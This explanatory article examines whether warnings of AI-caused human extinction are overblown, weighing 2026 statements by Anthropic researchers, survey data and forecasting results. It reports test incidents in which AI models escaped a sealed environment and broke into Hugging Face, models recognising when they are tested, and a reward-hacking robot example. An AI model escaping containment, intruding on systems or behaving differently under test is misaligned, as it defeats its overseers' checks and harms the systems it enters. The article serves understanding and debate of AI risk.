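# Are warnings that advanced AI could cause human extinction overblown?

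## What the warnings say and what would make them overblown

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) warn that systems more capable than humans could cause human extinction. For years the idea circulated mostly among AI researchers and a few interested communities outside the field. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, after staff at Anthropic, a leading AI company, stated it publicly and in their own names. Critics replied that the warnings were exaggerated or self-serving. Judging between them requires checking what each person claimed, because statements that newspapers print side by side often concern different outcomes and periods.

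### The posts of September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reproduced the core of his thread. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He added that executives speak soberly to the press but admit to more fear in private.

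Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied the same night that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was doing its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent systems safe and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He rated the risk from present models as low and was worried instead about AI that builds a smarter version of itself, which "is happening faster than we thought", according to a Sky News report carried by Gaydio.

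Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years. Marks gave no percentage anywhere in the thread. Joe Benton, also an Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

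Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026), and politicians in Washington and London responded within days. Hubinger's reply had a little over 10 million views when the BBC reported on it, in an article that Nairobi Law Monthly reprinted. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to timing, since the American public had already turned against data centres, and partly to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him more or less than Leike.

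### The basic terms

A frontier company, or frontier lab, is one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all mental work, but people use the term loosely. In *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed*, an NPR interview published by Michigan Public, Scott Niekum, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, described it as a system that does most or all human tasks at least as well as a human. *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, greeted an OpenAI model in September 2026 with the words "AGI has arrived". Forecasts about AGI are therefore hard to interpret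 unless the forecaster says which standard applies.

Superintelligence, a later stage, is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work. The introductory *Superintelligence FAQ* describes it as "a mind that is much more intelligent than any human". Many researchers expect it to result from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. This is what Coxon meant by "self-improving superintelligence".

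Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Niekum gives an example of how this can fail. An engineer wants a robot to jump and rewards it for every inch it gets off the ground. The robot climbs a ladder instead, earning the reward without jumping and perhaps scratching something with the ladder. Such a system is misaligned but not hostile. The worry about superintelligence is that a similar gap between instruction and intention could open in a system that people cannot correct or switch off, a condition known as loss of control.

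Besides extinction, people fear disempowerment, in which humanity survives but permanently loses the ability to decide its own future. The term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, including disempowerment. The slang term p(doom), short for "probability of doom", means a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. But as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. A p(doom) estimate is hard to compare with others unless the person giving it specifies an outcome and a date.

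### Earlier warnings, and why the figures do not line up

Hubinger's opinion was not new in the field. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the founding work on modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing did not commit them to a probability, a date or an account of how extinction would happen, so someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could sign in good conscience, as could someone who expected extinction. The statement is good evidence that many prominent people took the possibility seriously in 2023, but not that they would have accepted Hubinger's number.

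Reporters nonetheless tend to present such people as agreeing with one another. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, followed Hubinger's figure with those of Hinton, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as examples of the same position. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, counted Paul Christiano among those backing the extinction warning. Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, had spoken of a "meaningful risk" of losing control.

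| Speaker | Probability | Outcome | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade (by September 2036) | Maxwell |
| Jacob Coxon | none | AI "could kill us all" | end of the decade | Maxwell |
| Samuel Marks | none | extinction or similarly bad outcomes | possibly the next few years | Marks |
| Paul Christiano | "meaningful risk" | catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | the very near term | Chivers |
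| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | extinction | no date | Axios |
| Elon Musk | up to 20% | "doom", not further defined | no date | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date | Axios |

Only Hubinger's entry has a number, a definite outcome and a date. Even the entries that look firm vary between reports. Lichtenberg gives Hinton's 10–20% as the odds of "catastrophe", not extinction, and in another article that week Axios put Amodei's estimate at 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2022 estimate was also "more than 10%", but for a catastrophe by 2070, which allows more than thirty extra years.

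Warnings also lose their conditions when people repeat them. Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that in that case "most people could die". Both claims are conditional, and "most people" is not everyone. Maxwell makes the opposite mistake by introducing Hubinger's figure as the risk "without proper safeguards". Hubinger attached no such condition, so his figure, as written, already includes whatever chance he gives to safeguards arriving in time.

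The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, is a worse muddle because it combines a percentage that only Hubinger gave with a 2030 deadline that only Coxon gave. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10% risk over ten years would come to only 4% to 5% by the end of 2030. Hubinger presumably puts the risk in the early years lower still, because he thinks present models pose little danger. Criticism of the headline's figure therefore doesn't address a claim that either man made.

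### The claims inside Hubinger's sentence

Coxon's best-known sentence is mainly a report about what AI developers believe. Asking the developers would test it, and it would remain true if every one of them were mistaken. Hubinger endorsed that report and then went further by stating a probability of his own. This is a claim about the world, and it rests on several others that can be true or false separately:

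- Very capable AI comes soon.
- It acts against people.
- It is able to kill everyone.
- Nobody stops it in time.
- The probability of all this together is of the size he stated.

Hubinger does not think that today's models are about to kill anyone. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review, likewise found that current systems could not bring about a loss of control, Axios reported. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. Nearly all of Hubinger's estimate therefore depends on systems that do not yet exist, and these must arrive early enough for the disaster to happen before late 2036. Measured progress and forecasts help in judging whether they will, but both can mislead, because success on a well-defined test may not carry over to long, messy work in the real world.

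An AI need not hate people to act against them. It may pursue some aim, like the robot with the ladder, in a way that destroys what people depend on, or it may do what a malicious person tells it. Axios describes human misuse and loss of control as the two broad paths that experts worry about, and Hubinger's follow-up remarks suggest that he mainly meant loss of control. Existing systems provide some evidence about that path. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, during a test, had got out of a sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed intrusions by their own systems. These incidents show that models sometimes cross limits that nobody asked them to cross, but not that a far more capable model would keep going until people were dead. A clean record in tests would not be very reassuring either, because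 models can often tell when they are being tested. Coxon called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" in an interview with Axios for its *Scoop* (2026).

An AI inclined to kill everyone would also need the ability to do it. The BBC report in Nairobi Law Monthly pointed out that Hubinger did not explain how an AI would do so. The usual suggestions are engineered diseases and attacks on the infrastructure that keeps people fed and supplied. Killing everyone would be harder than killing a great many people, because some live on remote islands or in places that hardly depend on electricity. Nobody can run the experiment, so the evidence has to come from studying particular means of killing and how much of the population each could reach.

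The risk also depends on whether people would intervene. They might notice a dangerous system while it was still weak and shut it down, or stop building such systems altogether. They would have more time to respond to a slow, visible deterioration than to a sudden one, but competing companies might not act on what they saw. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, a number that later passed 1,300, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, which suggests that they did not expect their employers to slow down alone.

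The size of the probability is not a further event in the story. It is a judgement about how likely all the events are together, and a little arithmetic helps to show where people disagree. Write *A* for very capable AI arriving in time, *B* for its acting against people, *C* for its being able to kill everyone and *D* for nobody stopping it. Then

P(extinction) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B) × P(D, given A, B and C).

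In an invented example, one person gives 80% to *A* and 50% to each of the others, which makes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. A second person gives the same numbers except for *B*, to which she gives 5%, so her total is 1%. They disagree only about whether advanced AI would act against people, though they sound as if they disagree about AI in general. Evidence about the pace of progress would not bring them closer together. A third person gives 25%, 80%, 80% and 62.5%, and also arrives at 10%, though he disagrees with the first person about every part. Evidence that AGI is close would raise his estimate a great deal, because it is low mainly due to his doubt about the date, but would barely change the first person's.

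The "given" in each term matters. An AI able to kill everyone would probably also be hard to stop, so someone who estimates *D* as though for an ordinary computer program will get too low an answer. Splitting a story into ever more steps has a similar effect, because each step tempts the estimator to take off a little more, and because the disaster might come by a route that the list leaves out. On the other hand, a single vivid story can feel likely precisely because nobody has separated its parts. I do not think, and nor should the reader, that

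 the product is a measurement. Its use is to locate a disagreement.

### Ways a warning can be overblown

A critic who calls a warning overblown may mean that its estimate of the probability is too high. Plenty of serious researchers put the risk far below Hubinger's figure, and some put it at effectively zero because they do not expect the leap in capability he describes, as The Next Web observed in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Because that objection concerns a particular step, the arrival of very capable AI, evidence can bear on it, and it is much easier to assess than an objection that names no step.

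A warning may give too early a date even if the danger is real. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. If the story is accurate, the engineer was wrong about the timing, but that doesn't show he was wrong about what would follow. The timing still matters, because a danger thirty years away leaves more time for research than one five years away.

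A warning may also be overblown because the outcome it predicts is too extreme. An event that killed 99% of people would leave roughly 80 million alive, so a prediction of extinction would be wrong even though the event would be the worst in human history. Marks allowed for this by adding "similarly bad outcomes" in brackets, but Hubinger wrote "all humans". An argument that some people would survive therefore counts against Hubinger's wording, has much less force against Marks's, and has none against a warning of permanent disempowerment, which does not require anyone to die.

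The remaining complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI is already causing. Niekum, who signed the 2023 statement, also pointed to existing harms, such as false arrests after facial recognition systems misidentified Black people, but he saw these and the larger dangers as parts of one spectrum. How much concern a risk deserves depends on its probability, what is at stake and what people can do about it. Someone could therefore accept Hubinger's 10% and still make this complaint, for instance if she believes that people can do a good deal about false arrests but nothing useful about extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may still think that it gets far too little attention.

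Much of the public argument began with motive, which none of these complaints addresses. *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (PinkNews, 2026) reports that Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" by companies preparing to sell shares. Coxon denied that his post was a marketing stunt, and he had left Anthropic before any of his shares there vested. But neither sincerity nor self-interest determines whether a warning is right. A roofer who wants the work may be telling the truth about the leak. When the evidence is public, people can check a claim without having to trust the person who made it. Motive matters most when outsiders have to take somebody's word, for example about unreleased models that only employees have seen.

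## How many AI researchers share the concern

The people who spoke out in September 2026 were few, and nearly all had worked for the same company, but several teams have surveyed AI researchers more widely. The results seem to point in different directions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, found that the median researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. *What are AI researchers worried about?*, by O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL), found that only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, by Field (2025), surveyed 111 experts, of whom 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said people overstate them. In February 2026, 59 people who lead work on AI safety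 and related risks gave a median 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

These figures can all be accurate, because the teams put different questions to different people at different times.

| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | Response rate | What they gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | 15% | a probability |
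| O’Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI-related papers | 7.6% | their one greatest worry, in their own words |
| Field | published 2025 | 111 graduate students, authors and engineers | about 10% | agreement or disagreement with nine statements |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 people attending a meeting on existential risk | not reported | a probability |

### A probability and a top worry

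In October 2023, Grace's team at AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at the six venues in the previous year. To keep the questionnaire short, they gave most questions to a random part of the sample, and 1,321 people received the most general version of the extinction question. It asked for the probability of advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, so at least half of those people gave 5% or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean as 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very large probabilities. Accurate news reports can therefore leave quite different impressions depending on which figure they quote.

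Both figures cover extinction and disempowerment together. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 that nonetheless reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Grace acknowledges that the answers do not show how much of that probability is for literal extinction, and she mentions written comments suggesting that the share is low.

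The survey also did not ask about a single decade, so it is hard to compare with Hubinger's estimate. When Grace's team asked 655 other respondents about the chance of extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years, 41% gave at least 10%. Anyone who thinks AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years must also give more than 10% to this broader outcome over a hundred. So at most 41% of those researchers could have agreed with Hubinger's number in 2023. The true share was probably far smaller, because many of the 41% were probably thinking of disempowerment, or of the second half of the century.

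In June 2024 the UCL team emailed a survey to 99,516 people, randomly selected from those who had posted AI-related papers to an online repository since 2020. The survey included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", but did not ask for a probability of disaster. The team classed 3.4% of the 3,718 answers as existential risk and 4.0% as alignment and control. Even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

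The 3% and the 5% are compatible, because the first is a share of researchers and the second is a probability of extinction. If a hundred drivers were asked what worries them most about owning a car, most might mention repair bills or the price of fuel, and perhaps three would mention dying in a crash. The same hundred might still put their lifetime chance of dying in a crash at 1%, and the rarity of the worry would be no reason to think that estimate too high. Similarly, every researcher in the UCL sample could have believed in a 5% risk of extinction without any of them ranking it first. It could also be that the 3% were certain of extinction and everyone else put the risk at zero, and answers to the open question can't be used to distinguish these cases.

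Grace's respondents held both kinds of view. Her team asked roughly half of them how much concern eleven possible harms deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the harms. Two scenarios in which powerful AI systems have the wrong goals came seventh and tenth in a ranking by extreme concern. The same sample gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. If the UCL team had asked them its question, most would probably have written about something other than extinction.

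UCL's other headline, that 87% of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, is also compatible with researchers seeing a serious chance of disaster. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% thought them roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. In Grace's survey, 68% thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

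Field's figures are harder to convert into probabilities, because people who agree with a statement may have very different numbers in mind. In the sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since an aircraft engineer can think that passengers exaggerate the danger of flying and still believe she should be concerned about crashes.

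### How wording moves the answers

Grace's team knew from earlier surveys that wording affects answers, so they deliberately varied it. They asked every respondent about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Later, they also asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction.

| What the question asked about | Median | Gave at least 10% |
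|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, such as extinction, assuming that high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The medians are close together, which is some reassurance, but the 10% is odd. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet people who read the narrower question gave a median twice as high. Each person saw only one of the three versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but as a group they seem to have found the risk more believable when the question included a cause.

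Answers about timing shifted much more with how the question was asked. Respondents who were asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become 50% likely gave a combined answer of 17 years. Those asked for probabilities at fixed numbers of years gave a combined answer of 34 years. Combining both groups gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047. For every occupation, the date is 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The published dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

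Small probabilities are a particular problem. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". People may therefore write "5%" when they just mean "very unlikely". AI Impacts replies that someone with a tiny number in mind would more naturally write 0% or 1%, and that trying to express a tiny number would not explain the many answers of 10% and above. This is a persuasive argument that the typical respondent did not mean one in a million. It is weaker evidence that respondents could tell 5% from 2%, and medians of exactly 5% and 10% suggest that many chose a familiar round figure.

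Some researchers object to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some also told respondents to assume that machines will one day be able to outperform humans at everything, and he argued that almost any result could then support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly object that asking experts for probabilities conceals how varied and uncertain their views are.

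The table is relevant to two of these objections. Only the question about long-run impact included an instruction to assume that such machines will exist, and it drew the fewest estimates of 10% or more. The question that named a mechanism, loss of control, had a higher median, though van Erven wanted far more detail than that. Rewriting the questions to suit the critics therefore might not have produced lower numbers.

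Dietterich's broader complaint still holds. He doubts that most respondents analysed the risk carefully, and the survey did not ask them to justify their predictions. Grace and colleagues largely concede this, warning readers not to treat experts' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. Grace defends the survey on the grounds that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and a survey of guesses is enough to prove them wrong. Even inaccurate guesses would serve that purpose, provided they were sincere.

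An open question like UCL's avoids suggesting an answer, but someone then has to sort the replies into categories. Karanam, who spent a summer reading thousands of them, cautions in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. The UCL team also had separate categories for disempowerment (1.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%). Adding these to existential risk and to alignment and control gives 12%. That total is generous, since the team could put one reply in up to three categories and some of these respondents may not have been thinking of anything like extinction. On the other hand, a respondent who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a plague might well have been counted under malicious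 use, and Karanam observes that few of those who mentioned misuse described a specific case. A different sorting could reasonably have produced a figure several times higher than 3%, but none would have made fear of advanced AI the main worry of most researchers.

### Why the experts split

Field found that the beliefs behind the disagreement tend to go together. People who see AI as a controllable tool expect future systems to have no goals of their own, think humans can always switch off a badly behaved one, and consider warnings of catastrophe overblown. They also tend to want AGI sooner. Field defines AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Many of the correlations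 between these answers are moderate, so plenty of individuals will not fit either description.

The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will have the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. 63% of Field's respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but according to the body, that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) Another idea is scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew that term fairly well, 15% thought that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of everyone else.

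Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Worry may also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The sample also contained only about ten safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and were far more worried than the other respondents.

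Field's own experiment is a better test, and it gives little support to the theory that sceptics just don't know the arguments. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed with any of them. Only 87 respondents got past this stage, and a few minutes' reading teaches people little, so the result does not rule the theory out. But if sceptics only lacked an argument, we might have expected a passage by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, to change their views a little.

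Researchers who worry about AI risk and those who don't can each point to gaps in the other's knowledge. When Grace's team asked researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks stem from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". The safety researchers in Field's study were somewhat less familiar than their colleagues with standard machine-learning techniques.

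### Who answers, and who does not

Most recipients of large surveys of scientists don't respond, which leaves a lot of room for error. If the 85% who did not answer Grace's team would all have written zero, the true median for the field would be zero. The reported response rates also depend on who is counted. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, counting the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts reports 4% for the same survey, which matches the 4,260 people whose answers O'Donovan's team analysed. Grace's 15% also counts everyone who entered a response, but nearly all of them finished.

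Several things could have pushed Grace's numbers up. She accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more eager than others to take part, and people like Dietterich decline because they dislike the questions. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that Grace's team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who publish there might well have cared more about present harms.

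The team tried to limit selection bias by paying people to respond and by describing the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit on reaching a question about extinction. More tellingly, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so committed worriers are not keeping the median up. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and tended to give higher estimates, which even introduces some downward bias.

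UCL's sample may lean the other way as a guide to what the builders of frontier AI think. It covers everyone who posts papers in the relevant categories, including scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Someone who uses machine learning to read medical scans knows a good deal about how AI fails in practice but may never have thought about superintelligence. O'Donovan and colleagues regard the sample's breadth as a strength, because a few technology leaders and prominent scientists usually dominate public debate. They also acknowledge that the people who chose to answer are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

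Selection bias is clearest among the safety leaders, who were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for people who lead work on catastrophic risks. People seldom devote a career to preventing something they consider negligible. The lowest estimate was 5%, the same as the median in Grace's survey. Half of the estimates were between 14% and 50%, and the mean was 34%. The organisers warned that the sample probably leans towards people who already thought the risks deserved dedicated work.

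The safety leaders' 25% also covers more than extinction caused by AI. The question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?", which does not mention AI, so an answer could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. One respondent put extinction below 10% and was mainly worried about disempowerment. So even the safety leaders may not agree with Hubinger's 10% for extinction within a decade. They could still be right, and they have probably spent longer on the arguments than anyone else in these surveys. But those arguments brought most of them into the field, so their agreement with one another adds little evidence beyond the arguments themselves.

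*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people attending a public event at Harvard University put the existential risk from AI at 50.5% on average before it started. AI researchers had given a median of 5% when asked an earlier version of the question. Some of the gap may come from the later date and from changes to the question, which offered ranges to choose from and added the word "unimpeded". Most of it probably reflects who attends such an event.

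The estimates that reach the news come from an even narrower group, the people willing to state one in public. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two others in its notes alongside Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Researchers who think the risk is one in a thousand have less reason to announce it, and are less likely to make the news if they do.

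None of the surveys tests Coxon's central claim, which was about what people inside the frontier companies believe. Some of those people publish papers and may have answered, but the breakdowns by sector group them with the rest of industry. Karanam found the 3% about the same in industry as in universities, and UCL's respondents in firms were more likely than the others to name hype as their main worry. But most firms that employ AI researchers are not trying to build superintelligence, so these results are little evidence of what people at OpenAI or Anthropic think.

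### Answers from before 2025

Both large surveys are old by the field's standards and predate the progress of 2025 and 2026. Grace's respondents answered less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. UCL's answered in the summer of 2024. As Tech Brew noted, that was before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they reply.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which Grace's respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year in the previous six. Yet the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Researchers may now put the risk higher after two more years of progress, but that can't be assumed, because their risk estimates did not rise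 the last time their timelines shortened sharply.

Grace's team ran the survey again in 2024, and AI Impacts announced that the results were "coming soon", but the 2023 answers have remained the standard comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) used them as the benchmark for the answers 241 AI models gave to the same question. Because these models are trained on human writing, their 10% estimate is not independent evidence about the risk.

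Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, Grace's team asked researchers what rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower one. Alarm may have grown since then, but the two surveys asked different questions. A researcher can also want a slowdown because of jobs or misinformation without believing that AI is likely to kill anyone.

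## Whether AI progress has outrun expectations

Hubinger said that self-improving AI is coming faster than expected. A good way to check this is to compare what happened with forecasts written beforehand that gave a date and a measurable outcome. Memory is less reliable, because people forget what they used to think, and a striking result can make earlier progress look slow.

Anyone comparing AI progress with past forecasts can find both forecasts that AI overtook and bold promises that failed, so it is safer to start from a set of forecasts that somebody collected before knowing the answers. A single miss is also weak evidence, since a forecaster who gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events should expect one of them to happen. And most people give ranges that are too narrow. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges they were 90% sure of. Their ranges for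 a question about programming contests were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever happened. People who forecast like that will often be surprised, whether progress is slow or fast.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest forecasting tournament on human extinction, ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Some of its 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The others were mostly domain experts, specialists in a subject such as AI, nuclear weapons or disease. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate, and were rewarded for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Because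 nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers also rewarded accurate forecasts of smaller events that might come first and good guesses about what other participants would say, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median domain expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Extinction meant a fall in the population to below 5,000. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were about 3% and 0.38%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and few participants changed their minds after months of argument.

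Neither figure comes from a representative sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, where AI risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, as did 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, wrote that he had not noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with, which suggests that the experts' 3% is not an estimate by people who build AI. He also found that many of the superforecasters, whose figure was 0.38%, suspected recent progress was hype.

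By the summer of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about what AI could do. For those four, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
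| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results had been independent, the chance of seeing all of them would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But better language models improved all four results, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

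The same forecasters were too hopeful about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. In both fields, the experts expected more of new technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. So the tournament doesn't support a general rule that cautious forecasters underestimate technology, or that experts forecast it better.

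### Accuracy and views on risk

The institute divided the participants into four groups, from least to most accurate on the 38 questions, and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore gives no reason to trust either the worried or the sceptics more. This weakens the argument people who worry about AI could make, that the sceptics lost their authority by failing to see AI coming. It also weakens the sceptics' possible reply that the superforecasters' low number deserves more weight because they are the best forecasters available.

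It was a weak test, though. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and the groups of participants differed little in skill, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate. The questions also covered three years at most, while the risk estimates run to the end of the century. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* raises a similar doubt about superforecasters in general, because they proved their skill on near-term current events and it may not carry over to something radically new.

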